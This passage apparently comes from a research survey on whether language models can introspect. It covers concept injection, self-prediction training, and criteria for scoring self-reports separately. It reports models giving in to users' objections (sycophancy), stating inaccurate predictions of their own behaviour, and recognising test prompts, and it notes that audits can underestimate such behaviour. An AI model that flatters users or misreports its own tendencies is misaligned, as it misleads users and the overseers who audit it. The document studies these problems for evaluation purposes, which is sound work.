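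The researchers found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Prompts in that study could contradict what a model knew, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations supported each answer, Paris and Rome. Classifiers that saw only the vectors for "France" and "Rome" were about as accurate as Llama 3 70B and more accurate than Gemma 3 27B. When predicting support for the correct answer, for example, they scored 57% on Gemma's labels, while Gemma scored 48%.

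These controls show only that the models could have succeeded without looking inside. The test with shuffled labels is also very demanding. A model might be unable to report an arbitrary direction in its activations but still able to report states it uses.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the cues from a related test of whether models can control their activations. In earlier work, a model could succeed by writing a sentence with the right content. Here it had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score, without being told that the score came from its activations. In one set of neutral sentences, the activations drifted towards positive sentiment whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment or was random. Across four models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they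 were small and inconsistent.

### Injected concepts

Concept injection avoids cues in the input because the prompt stays the same whether or not the researcher injects anything. To inject "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. The model passed if it reported an injected thought before writing the word and then named the concept correctly.

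Claude Opus 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models tested reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

Singh and colleagues agree that this test requires privileged access, but they doubt that it shows second-order computation. In Lindsey's trials, a model that detects only that something is unusual would give the same answers as one that detects a change to its activations. So they added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

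Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had shown the same pattern as Claude on the original test, but they often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The researchers then added "manipulated text" as a possible answer. Llama performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original result but also failed when given three options. The researchers could not run the test on Claude because its activations are accessible only within Anthropic.

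They conclude that the reports may come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular. Lindsey had already suggested such a mechanism, and not everyone thinks it rules out introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that noticing an internally caused change counts as introspective access if the report depends on the change, the change influences the report through the model's internal processing, and the report is not a direct translation of the change into an answer.

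The obsession prompts probably changed the models' activations as well, so a model that monitored itself could notice something unusual in both cases. Singh and colleagues accept that such a model might not know the source, but they object that models could give the same reports without monitoring themselves. For example, an injection could make the activations unusually large, and large activations could directly raise the probability of the sentence "My activations were altered". The report would then be reliable, but nothing in the network would need to represent the activations as the network's own state.

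They would find it more convincing if the internal signal responded to several kinds of abnormal processing and the model also used it elsewhere, for example to express less confidence. The signal should also distinguish an injection from anything else that makes the activations large.

### Detection without identification

A model can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses and named the right concept in 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%.

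The wrong guesses suggest that the models had little access to the concept itself. With partial access, Qwen might have guessed a related word, such as "ship" for "ocean". Instead, 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

Even correctly naming an injected concept is weak evidence of inside access, because the injection makes a model more likely to talk about that concept anyway. In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, where the model could read it. Qwen then named the concept correctly up to 17.7 percentage points more often, and its detection rate rose by up to 11.4 points.

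Some of the reported detections were also false in a way that Lindsey's controls would not reveal. At many layers, injecting a concept made Qwen as likely to report a thought injected into another model as one injected into itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of responses, and it answered yes in 16.3% of responses when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen still reported its own injected thoughts more often at this setting than it made any of these other claims, so part of the effect remained after these controls.

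Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, examined how detection works inside Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They found many features, meaning patterns of activity that respond to particular things, that become more active when someone injects a concept. These features suppress others in later layers that normally make the model answer "no". When the researchers reset the later features to their usual values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on largely different mechanisms.

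This is evidence that a causal path inside the network connects the injected concept to the report. It also makes it unlikely that the injected patterns just happen to push the model towards "yes". But the circuit could be the kind of detector Singh and colleagues describe, which responds to an unusual state without representing it as the model's own.

The ability seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The base version of Gemma reported an injection at least as often in trials without one (about 42%) as in trials with one. But training the assistant to refuse certain requests may suppress correct reports. When the researchers removed the activation direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%.

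### Training models to explain their own computations

The most positive results come from models that learn to report on themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on three tasks in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In the first task, a model describes what a feature responds to, such as city names.

In the second task, the researchers change a model's activations and the explainer predicts the result. For example, the model reads "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replace some of its activations with those for "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether the answer changes, and to what. In the third task, it predicts how a model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. The table shows how often each explainer got Qwen3-8B's results completely right.

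| Explainer | Changed activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained it, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But their results on the first task support the objection about similarity. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on the same features, but Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0, so Llama-3.1-8B had no advantage over a similar model.

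The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but it scored 74.1 after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Li and colleagues conclude that similar activations help an explainer. Singh and colleagues argue that the self-advantage in such studies follows from the architecture, because a model already works with activations in its own format, while another model must first learn to translate them.

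In the first two tasks, the researchers also gave the explainer the activations as part of its input, so it only had to interpret them and didn't have to detect anything about its own current state. This criticism doesn't apply to the third task, where the explainer received only text and Qwen's advantage was largest, at 25 percentage points. But the only peer in that task was Llama, a model from a different family, so similarity could still explain the gap.

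Self-explanation can be useful even if a sibling would do equally well. With 0.8% of the training data for the first task, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71–89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. Qwen reached 24–66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also reports that a model trained to describe its own actions did substantially better than outside models trained on the same data.

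However, a trained model may give correct reports because it has learned which words to say, without using the state it describes. This problem is known as causal bypass. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), finetuning can teach models to report internal signals, and researchers can trace those reports to the signals. The experiments don't show whether models have privileged access before such training.

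### What each definition permits

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable. Whether models also introspect depends on the definition:

- **A fact about oneself that a stronger model with the same training data doesn't report.** By Binder and colleagues' definition, their trained models introspect about features of short answers, even if similarity explains their advantage.
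- **An accurate description caused by the internal state it describes.** By Comşa and Shanahan's definition, models introspect when they correctly detect an injected concept. Reports about temperature count only if they are accurate because of the temperature.
- **A method more reliable than any that an outsider could use at the same or lower cost.** By Song and colleagues' definition, the temperature reports fail, and predictions of short answers probably do too.
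- **An accurate report that depends on the state, through an internal route and a representation of being in that state.** By Lindsey's definition, some models introspect some of the time, but he has only indirect evidence for the representation.
- **Privileged access and second-order computation.** By Singh and colleagues' definition, nobody has yet shown that a language model introspects.

Whether a correct self-report shows inside access also depends on what an outside observer is allowed to do. Aoki and colleagues compare the model with an observer who knows only its input and output texts. By that standard, the models in Plunkett and colleagues' study had privileged access to their decision weights, because they reported the weights in conversations that contained none of their choices. Singh and colleagues point out that an observer who is allowed to sample the models' choices can estimate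 the same weights.

But estimating five weights requires observing many choices, while a self-report takes only one question. A self-report might therefore be more reliable than an estimate made with the same amount of computation, in which case it could meet Song and colleagues' definition. None of these researchers report that comparison.

For injected concepts, the comparison with an outsider depends on whether the outsider may read the activations. A user who sees only the conversation can't tell whether a researcher has injected something, so the model's report gives the user information that the text doesn't contain. A developer who can read the activations could probably train a simple classifier to detect injections more accurately than the model, which misses most of them.

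## When a report and the behaviour influence each other

A model's self-report can come true because the model made it. Comparing how well the model and an outside observer describe the model's behaviour leaves this out, because it treats the behaviour as fixed. Suppose a tester asks a model whether it would give up a correct answer if a user objected, and the model says it would not. In the same conversation, the tester then asks where the oxygen released in photosynthesis comes from, the model correctly answers "water", and the tester objects. The model may keep its answer because its earlier statement is still in the context. Without the tester's first question, it might have switched to "carbon dioxide".

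Similarly, people's behaviour can change when they answer survey questions about it. Researchers call this the mere-measurement effect. Blandfort and Pawar list the absence of this effect among the assumptions of their test.

### Forecasts and commitments

"I would not change my answer" can be a forecast or a commitment. If the model then gives in, either the forecast was wrong or the model has broken its commitment. The error is in the statement in the first case and in the behaviour in the second.

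The wording of a report often leaves open whether it is a forecast or a commitment. Llama's 0% for every exam subject was wrong as a forecast, but it would be a good answer as a commitment.

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), a summary of his book on how people know their own minds, the philosopher Richard Moran makes a related distinction between theoretical and deliberative questions. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering something that was already the case, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making a decision. Someone who wonders what to wear usually comes to know what they will wear by choosing it, rather than by predicting it from what they wore last week.

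Moran uses this to explain how people can know what they believe without observing themselves. Someone who wants to know whether they believe it will rain can consider whether it will rain. They also learn what they believe from their conclusion, provided that their reasons really settle the matter. In his *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran stresses this condition and calls the capacity "partial, fragile, and imperfect".

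He illustrates its limits with an example from Sartre, a gambler who has resolved to stop but keeps breaking his resolutions. The gambler's record suggests that he will play tonight, but if he treats the question as one to decide rather than forecast, he answers that he won't. Either answer can be an evasion, since he may use the prediction as an excuse to play, or deceive himself by ignoring his record.

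But not every statement people make about themselves without evidence is a decision. *Moran, Authority and Estrangement* (2003), a handout for an MIT philosophy course, objects that people often report beliefs they already hold. If you ask someone whether they believe they live in Cambridge, they don't think the question through again.

A model could answer "Would you give in?" by weighing the reasons for giving in and concluding that it shouldn't. That answer is a good forecast only if the same reasons control what the model does when a user actually objects. A tester can check whether the model behaves the same way when its answer is no longer in the conversation.

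### What happens in a new conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues made this comparison in June 2026 with 11 models and four tasks. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, saw someone else's conflicting opinion, and answered again. In the risk task, it decided how many cards to turn over in a game where some cards carry a penalty. In the honesty task, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. The fourth task tested for stereotyped associations.

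The models also filled in questionnaires about particular ways of doing each task. For sycophancy, one version described a policy of judging independently and another a policy of deferring when uncertain. The model rated statements about the policy, such as whether it intended to follow it. The prompts contained no instruction to behave consistently and no mention of a later task. Each model had 54 runs per task, one for each of the two policies under each of 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt.

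The researchers correlated the ratings with how closely the behaviour followed the policy, once with the questionnaire and the task in the same session and once with them in separate sessions. The last two columns of the table show the correlation between the two arrangements, first for the self-reports and then for the behaviour.

| Task | Report and behaviour, same session | Report and behaviour, separate sessions | Reports across arrangements | Behaviour across arrangements |
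|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

Within the same session, models' intentions predicted their sycophancy about as well as people's intentions typically predict what they do. In separate sessions the link disappeared, and the last two columns show why. The models described themselves in much the same way in both arrangements, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. They gave in to the conflicting opinion 0% of the time after the questionnaire about independent judgment, 43% after the one about deferring, and 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation.

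The link held up much better for honesty, but only in a few models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97 in separate sessions, while seven other models had 0.15 or less. Across all four tasks, only Haiku and Llama kept a clearly positive link. Haiku's correlation fell from +0.75 to +0.65, and Llama's rose from +0.38 to +0.66. But Llama also predicted 0% sycophancy for every exam subject, so such a link evidently doesn't mean that a model can predict how its behaviour varies between topics.

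Kocielnik and colleagues think that where the link between self-report and behaviour persists, training has probably shaped both, so neither has to influence the other. But a shared origin doesn't make the self-report correct. On the test of implicit bias, the link was stable but negative. The researchers compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias make it stronger. A simpler explanation is that the models endorsed unbiased answers more than intuitive ones but gave stereotyped answers in either case.

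The researchers also checked whether the models merely lacked a stable character to describe. Assigning the models 30 personas made their self-reports more consistent between sessions. But it did not restore any of the lost links in any model, and the correlation for sycophancy only reached +0.09.

### The question or the answer

These results show that having a questionnaire in the conversation changes behaviour, but not whether the change comes from the questions or from the model's own answers. A questionnaire about independent judgment, for example, could work as a hint that the user wants independent judgment.

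For each combination of settings, Kocielnik and colleagues calculated how much a model's stated intention differed between the two questionnaires, and how much its behaviour differed. If the stated intention drives the behaviour, a larger difference in one should go with a larger difference in the other. The correlation was +0.46 for risk-taking but −0.02 for sycophancy. Even a general personality questionnaire that didn't mention the task lowered the rate of giving in from 55% to 17%. The wording of the questions may therefore explain the effect on sycophancy better than the models' replies do.

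To isolate the effect of a model's own answer, a researcher can write the answer for it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this with 22 open models. A conversation might ask "Is chess a sport?" and show the model's reply as "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. The model then answers another question about chess. With ℓ for the log odds that it says yes to this second question, the effect of the first answer is

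κ = ℓ(after "Yes") − ℓ(after "No").

The two versions differ in a single token, so only the first answer can cause the difference. Armstrong measured this difference for 3,600 pairs of questions.

The first answer affected the second in every model. In 15 of the 19 models trained as assistants, a "Yes" to the first question made a "Yes" to the second less likely in most pairs. That can be consistent, since someone who considers chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. But logic can't be the whole explanation, because the effect changed with the prompt even when the questions were the same. In one Qwen3 model, an earlier "Yes" made a later "Yes" more likely in 81% of pairs when the prompt asked it to act as a helpful assistant, but in only 12% when the prompt asked it to act as a survey respondent.

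Armstrong's questions concerned games, foods, animals and social groups, and the models had not chosen their first answers. A similar test of self-reports would insert either "I would give in" or "I would not" before the sycophancy task. If a model's behaviour matched whichever statement was inserted, the statement would be acting as an instruction.

### Training on one's own record

Testing a model's behaviour in a separate session from its self-report keeps the report from influencing the behaviour through the context. Training a model to report on itself can also affect its behaviour, because finetuning it to describe itself changes the same weights that produce its behaviour.

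Blandfort and Pawar tested this with four models and many yes-or-no questions in 151 categories. For each category, they measured how much more often a model affirmed something when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". If a model says "yes" to 80% of questions like "Do you enjoy poetry?" but "no" to only 50% of questions like "Do you dislike poetry?", its gap is 30 percentage points. These gaps vary a lot between models, so a model can't predict its own gap just by knowing how AI systems usually answer.

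In each training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was its own measured rate of "yes" answers. After training, the researchers tested the model on 40 categories it had not trained on and measured its behaviour again. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured gaps, and how much the training changed the gaps.

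| Model | Before training | After training, against its new behaviour | After training, against its old behaviour | Change in the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed what they were predicting. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. If M₀ is the original model and Mₖ the result of round k, a developer could keep correcting for the change by computing

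Mₖ₊₁ = finetune(M₀, measured behaviour of Mₖ)

until another round no longer changes the behaviour. The model would then have learned a record that is still true of it. Gemma came close after a single round because its behaviour barely changed.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a finetuned model partly describes its behaviour from before finetuning, and they name Llama as the clearest case. Their figures support this for Qwen, whose predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. But the figures as labelled suggest the opposite for Llama, whose predictions seem to have largely changed with its behaviour, as GPT-4o's did in Binder and colleagues' changed-behaviour test. However, correlation doesn't measure the overall level, so Llama could have ranked the categories correctly while still stating out-of-date rates.

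Self-reports can also become more accurate because training makes a model behave more like other models. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, by 0.13, so only about 0.09 of the gain was specific to Llama. For Gemma, the gain was 0.41, of which 0.29 was specific to Gemma.

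### Training behaviour to fit the description

A developer could also make use of the influence between a model's reports and its behaviour. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) proposes training models both to describe their behaviour accurately and to behave as they describe. One copy of the post is dated February 2024, but its own citation gives February 2026, and it discusses Anthropic experiments on introspection that came after the earlier date.

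Li calls a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between what it says about itself and how it behaves or works internally. The definition has three parts:

- **Self-consistency.** The model's descriptions of itself are accurate. This is stricter than mere agreement among its outputs.
- **Causality.** A change in the behaviour changes the description, and a change in the description changes the behaviour.
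- **Privileged access.** The model describes itself better than another model does with equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

Her example is a model that makes medical diagnoses. If developers train it to be less sycophantic, it should start to describe itself as less sycophantic. If they instead train it only to say that it ignores users' suggestions, it should start to ignore them.

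Li expects this second kind of training to make models more predictable, because it would push them to rely on mechanisms that people can describe in words. A user could also ask a model to stop considering gender, and the model would change how it decides. The training method in *Self-CTRL* applies a similar idea.

The training could also fail in a way that is hard to notice. A model that learns to say "I ignore users' suggestions" may learn only the sentence and go on following the suggestions. Li credits Samuel Marks with the related objection that training may disrupt the mechanism that connects descriptions to behaviour instead of acting through it. She accepts that a model can be introspective even if the connection doesn't survive every kind of training. As one remedy, she suggests training only parameters that play no part in introspection. She also points out that descriptions go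 out of date as training changes the behaviour, so developers would have to keep producing new ones or hope that the behaviour doesn't change much.

Success would create a different problem for her definition. If a model reliably follows the rule "I ignore users' suggestions", anyone who has read that sentence can predict its behaviour as well as the model can. Li lets the outside model see the first model's outputs, and the sentence is one of them. So the better a short description fits the model's behaviour, the less privileged the model's access to that behaviour becomes, though this would matter little to a developer who wants a predictable model.

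### Is it self-knowledge?

People often know what they will do because they have decided to do it. Someone who decides to leave at noon knows when they will leave, even if nothing in their past determined the time. The philosopher Victoria McGeer holds that people have authority over their own minds because they can shape their mental states, rather than because they describe them accurately. On this view, a model that says it will keep its answer, and then keeps it because it said so, can know its behaviour as an agent does.

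However, being able to shape an attitude doesn't guarantee describing it correctly. *Elusive reasons* (2003) argues from studies in social psychology that people can shape their attitudes and still lack authority when they describe them. Deciding also differs from obeying. If a tester inserts "I would give in" or "I would not" and the model would follow either one equally readily, the statement controls the behaviour, but nothing about the model made that statement the right one. A person's decision usually rests on reasons that still apply after they have forgotten announcing it, whereas the effect in the sycophancy task disappeared as soon as the text was removed.

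Whether a match between self-report and behaviour shows self-knowledge depends largely on which conversations the report covers. "I will keep my answer in this conversation" can be self-knowledge even if the model made it true by saying it. "I don't give in to users" also covers conversations in which the model has made no such statement, and a match within one session is not evidence that the claim holds in those.

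Agreement between a model's report and its behaviour is easier to accept as self-knowledge when developers produce it by training, provided that they measure the behaviour again and find that it fits the description in new conversations. The model then has accurate information about itself, even though its behaviour changed to fit the description. Similarly, a person who has trained themselves to be punctual can know that they are punctual. But the result would not show that the model can discover tendencies nobody has trained it to describe.

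### When agreement is enough

Some users don't need a model to have self-knowledge. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant whether it favours sellers who pay for promotion, and it replies that it will go only by the customer's requirements. The customer needs this to hold for the rest of the conversation, whether the reply described an existing tendency or created one. Testing the assistant's behaviour in a separate session would be wrong for this customer, because it would remove the statement that may be causing the assistant to behave as it said.

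A developer could use the effect on purpose. If a questionnaire about independent judgment lowers the rate of giving in from 55% to 0%, a similar text at the start of every conversation might do the same. The developer would still have to check how long the effect lasts, since Kocielnik and colleagues used only short exchanges, and whether the model still changes its answer when the user has a good objection.

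Agreement between a self-report and behaviour in the same conversation isn't enough to show that the report will hold in other conversations. A company might, for example, interview a model before release and then deploy it without the interview in its context. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that a safety audit based on same-session tests could seriously underestimate sycophancy, and they recommend using separate sessions to predict behaviour in deployment.

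A commitment also doesn't help with past behaviour. If a doctor asks whether a patient's suggestion influenced a diagnosis the model has just given, the doctor needs a correct account of how the model reached that diagnosis. Even if the model commits to ignoring such suggestions from now on, and does ignore them, the diagnosis it has already given may still be wrong.

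## Criteria for measuring and reporting the capacities separately

The customer who asks about a shopping assistant's promises and the doctor who asks about a past diagnosis rely on different capacities. A single published score for "introspection" helps neither of them, because they can't tell which capacity it measures.

The criteria below are this report's own proposal. They build on published experiments, but nobody has tested whether evaluations that follow them lead to better decisions.

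### When to report two scores

Testers should report two capacities separately if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The self-reports have different targets, such as a single output, a rate, the correctness of an answer or the reasons for it.
2. A known control could change one score without changing the other.
3. A decision depends on which of the two capacities the model has.

A tester can apply the first condition by asking what would make a self-report true. A single reply is enough to check whether "I would keep this answer" is true, but not "I rarely give in" or "I kept my answer because I rechecked the biology".

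The second condition covers scores that share a target but measure different things. For example, the same-session and separate-session results for sycophancy differed in Kocielnik and colleagues' tests.

The third condition depends on who will use the results. If a hospital wants a doctor to review the cases where a model will give in, it needs to know whether the model can predict them individually. A buyer who only wants to know which of two models gives in less can ignore self-reports and measure the behaviour.

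One agreement score is enough when only stability matters. Suppose a company needs a model to sort customer complaints into twelve categories and wants the same complaint to get the same label next month. It can have each candidate model label the same 500 complaints twice and count how often the labels match. It should also compare some labels with those of human staff, but neither test involves a self-report. If the company later lets the model skip complaints when its confidence is low, it will also need to test whether the model's confidence is lower when its labels are wrong.

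### Two models with the same agreement score

Suppose a tester runs 100 trials on each of two models. In each trial, the model gives a correct answer and predicts whether it will keep that answer if the user objects. The user then objects in the same conversation. Model A always predicts that it will keep its answer. Model B predicts "keep" 50 times and "give way" 50 times, and is right 40 times for each prediction.

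| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts "keep" | 100 | 50 |
| Actually keeps its answer | 80 | 50 |
| Predictions that match the behaviour | 80% | 80% |
| Always guessing the commonest outcome | 80% | 50% |
| Gain over that baseline | 0 points | 30 points |

Both models correctly predict whether they will keep their answers when challenged 80% of the time. But anyone who knew that A usually keeps its answers could match its score by always guessing "keep". The same strategy would be right only half the time for B, so B's predictions contain information about individual challenges.

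That information could be useful to a doctor who reviews every case in which B predicts it will give way. The doctor would look at 50 cases and catch 40 of the 50 in which B does give way. A never predicts that it will give way, so the doctor would review none of its cases and miss all 20 in which it does.

However, B gave up 50 correct answers and A only 20, so a hospital without time for reviews should choose A. Testers should therefore report the behaviour next to any score for predicting it. A might also have correctly answered "80%" if the tester had asked how often it keeps its answers, but the test only allowed "keep" or "give way".

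### The same model in new conversations

The tester now asks B for its predictions in one set of conversations and challenges it in another. B's predictions are right 56% of the time. Always guessing the most common outcome would still be right 50% of the time, and a peer model with the same information predicts B's behaviour correctly 55% of the time.

The 80% from the first test supports the claim that if B says it will keep its answer, it will probably do so in that conversation. A user can rely on this whether B foresaw its behaviour or the statement caused it.

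The fall from 80% to 56% is much larger than chance would explain. Most of the match evidently depended on having the prediction, or at least the question about it, in the conversation. Writing the prediction on B's behalf, as Armstrong did with other answers, would show which of these mattered.

B's 56% accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict its behaviour in new conversations. With 100 challenges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 65%, which includes the 50% baseline. Even if the six-point advantage is real, it would hardly help the doctor. If B again predicted "give way" 50 times, the doctor would catch 28 of the 50 cases in which it gives way by reviewing those predictions, compared with about 25 by reviewing 50 cases at random.

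The peer's 55% means the test found no sign of information available only to B. B may still have some, because the two models may be right about different challenges. They could share 55 correct predictions or as few as 11. The tester should therefore also count the challenges that only one model predicted correctly.

B's repeatability could change the interpretation of these results. If B had a 60% chance of one outcome and a 40% chance of the other on every challenge, two runs would agree only 52% of the time, and even a perfect predictor would be right only 60% of the time on average. B's 56% would then be close to the best possible result. It would be poor if B always reacted to the same challenge in the same way, because a perfect predictor would then score 100%.

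### A reporting table

The table lists what a tester should report, with the results for B filled in. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | What to report | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | How often repeated predictions agree, and how often repeated behaviour does | Not measured |
| Baseline | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest outcome | 50% in both tests |
| Same-session accuracy | Accuracy with the prediction still in the conversation | 80% (71–87%) |
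| Separate-session accuracy | Accuracy with the behaviour measured in a new conversation | 56% (46–65%) |
| Peer control | Accuracy of another model with the same information | 55% (45–64%) |
| Generic-subject control | Accuracy when the question is about AI systems in general | Not measured |
| Tracking | Whether predictions follow a change in behaviour | Not measured |
| Faithfulness | Whether the stated reasons affected the behaviour, and whether important ones are missing | Not measured |

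Testers should keep the rows marked "not measured", because they show which claims have no support. B's developer could say that B's predictions usually come true within a conversation, but these results would not support the claim that B knows when it will give in or understands why.

A developer could fill in the tracking row by adapting Binder and colleagues' changed-behaviour test. This would involve training B to give way on different questions, then scoring its new predictions on the challenges where its behaviour changed.

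Faithfulness needs its own row because a model can predict its behavior perfectly and still misstate the causes. Suppose B correctly predicts that it will give way and later says the user's argument convinced it. The tester can replace the argument with a bare "That's wrong". If B gives way just as often, the argument probably wasn't the reason.

The same controls work for other kinds of self-report, but the measure of success changes. For self-reported rates, the tester would report the correlation across situations and the average error instead of accuracy. For self-reported confidence, the tester would report measures of calibration and discrimination.

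### Cost, noise and models that hardly differ

These tests take 900 short conversations, fewer than some existing audits use. Challenging B five times on each of the 100 questions takes 500, collecting one set of predictions each from B, the peer and the generic question takes 300, and the same-session test takes 100. The baseline requires no further conversations because the tester can calculate it from the same records. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit with about 4,100 investigations per model, most of them containing many conversations.

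The time and compute required are a better reason to skip measurements when one run of a task takes hours, or when a test requires training the model, as tracking does. An outside tester often can't train the model. In such cases, it makes sense to measure only the rows that a decision depends on and mark the others as not measured.

Noise is a more serious problem. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 56% from a baseline of 50%, the tester needs about 540 challenges. If the tester compares B with a peer, and exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the challenges, detecting an advantage of five percentage points takes about 630 challenges and detecting an advantage of one point takes about 16,000. A tester should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

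With more rows, a striking result is also more likely to appear by chance, like the self-advantage that disappeared in Blandfort and Pawar's held-out data. Averaging the rows would reduce the noise, but the average could stay the same while separate-session accuracy fell and repeatability rose.

The peer control is also less informative when the models hardly differ, as in Ashuach and colleagues' full test sets. If the peer reacts just like B in 95 of the 100 challenges, B can show that it knows something the peer doesn't in only the other five. A tester should report how often the two models behave differently and show the results for those challenges separately. If there are too few of them, the tester should record "could not be tested" rather than "no self-knowledge".

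A model that never gives in can't show any gain over the baseline. If the question matters enough, developers can give models different tendencies on purpose, as Plunkett and colleagues did with random decision weights.

### Benchmarks that try to separate the capacities

*Me, Myself, and π* introduces Introspect-Bench, a benchmark that scores four tasks separately. In the first, the model predicts single words, and in the second, it predicts the outcome of reasoning. In the third, it sees one of its responses and several versions of a question, and has to pick the version that led to the response. In the fourth, it writes clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of the model has to guess.

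Its designers conclude that success on one task doesn't reliably carry over to the others. Correlations between pairs of tasks support this, ranging from −0.30 to +0.56 across ten models. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average mainly because it scored 60.7% at picking the right question, while no other model exceeded 47.1%. Llama 3.3 70B did best on both prediction tasks. Ten models are too few for precise correlations, though, and every model scored above 90% on the clues, which leaves little variation to compare.

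Separate scores still need a baseline. The paper describes five candidate questions for the picking task, but the prompt it prints lists three. The lowest score was 36.3%, which would be well above chance with five candidates (20%) but only slightly above it with three (33%). In the clue task, a good clue to "lighthouse" would help almost any model, so a model's score with its own clues should be compared with its score with another model's. The paper does compare self-prediction with prediction by peers, but its main test combines all four tasks, so the result doesn't show on which tasks models had an advantage.

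AwarenessBench averages 15 scores into four, for metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness, and then averages those four into one. Li and colleagues also publish the 15 scores and warn that the overall score can hide large gaps. But some of the 15 scores already mix different abilities.

One of them measures whether models know the limits of their knowledge. A model answers a question, then says whether it knows how to solve it, and the score is the share of questions where this judgment matches whether its answer was correct. Models A and B would tie on this measure. The questions come from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two very difficult benchmarks. A model that got 10% of them right could score 90% by always saying that it doesn't know. Another score, for confidence, is 1 minus the expected calibration error, so it doesn't reward discrimination.

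A third score measures whether a model lists the conditions needed to solve a problem, although it resembles a test of faithfulness. The model solves a problem that contains both necessary and irrelevant conditions, then lists the ones it used. Li and colleagues compare this list with the necessary conditions, so a model loses points if it correctly reports relying on an irrelevant one, and gets full marks for listing the necessary ones whether or not it used them.

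This score and the one for repeating the same answers to personal questions tend to fall as the total rises. Li and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in current training and suggest watching both scores as warning signs in safety reviews. The fall in the second score could simply mean that stronger models vary their answers more when nothing depends on them.

Bai's *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (2026) compares three ways of describing a model in words. The first is to ask the model. The second uses an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into it. The third uses a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words that another network can use to reconstruct the activation.

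In the prediction task, the methods had to predict what would happen in a story before the model wrote it, for example whether the lighthouse would be old. Training improved self-reports and the activation oracle only slightly. The autoencoder's descriptions left over 95% of the benchmark's questions unaddressed, so Bai's team had another model extract predictions from them. 60.8% of these predictions matched the story. That figure has no baseline, and someone might have been able to make some of the predictions, such as a storm, knowing only that the story was about a lighthouse keeper.

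The team's explanation task used three methods to check whether a model took its prompt for a test. For Qwen2.5 7B, self-reports indicated this most often, while the other two methods did so in less than 5% of cases. But all the prompts came from benchmarks, so a method that always answered "this is a test" would have scored 100%. The ranking also varied by model, with the oracle scoring higher than self-reports for Qwen3 8B and lower for Gemma 2 9B.

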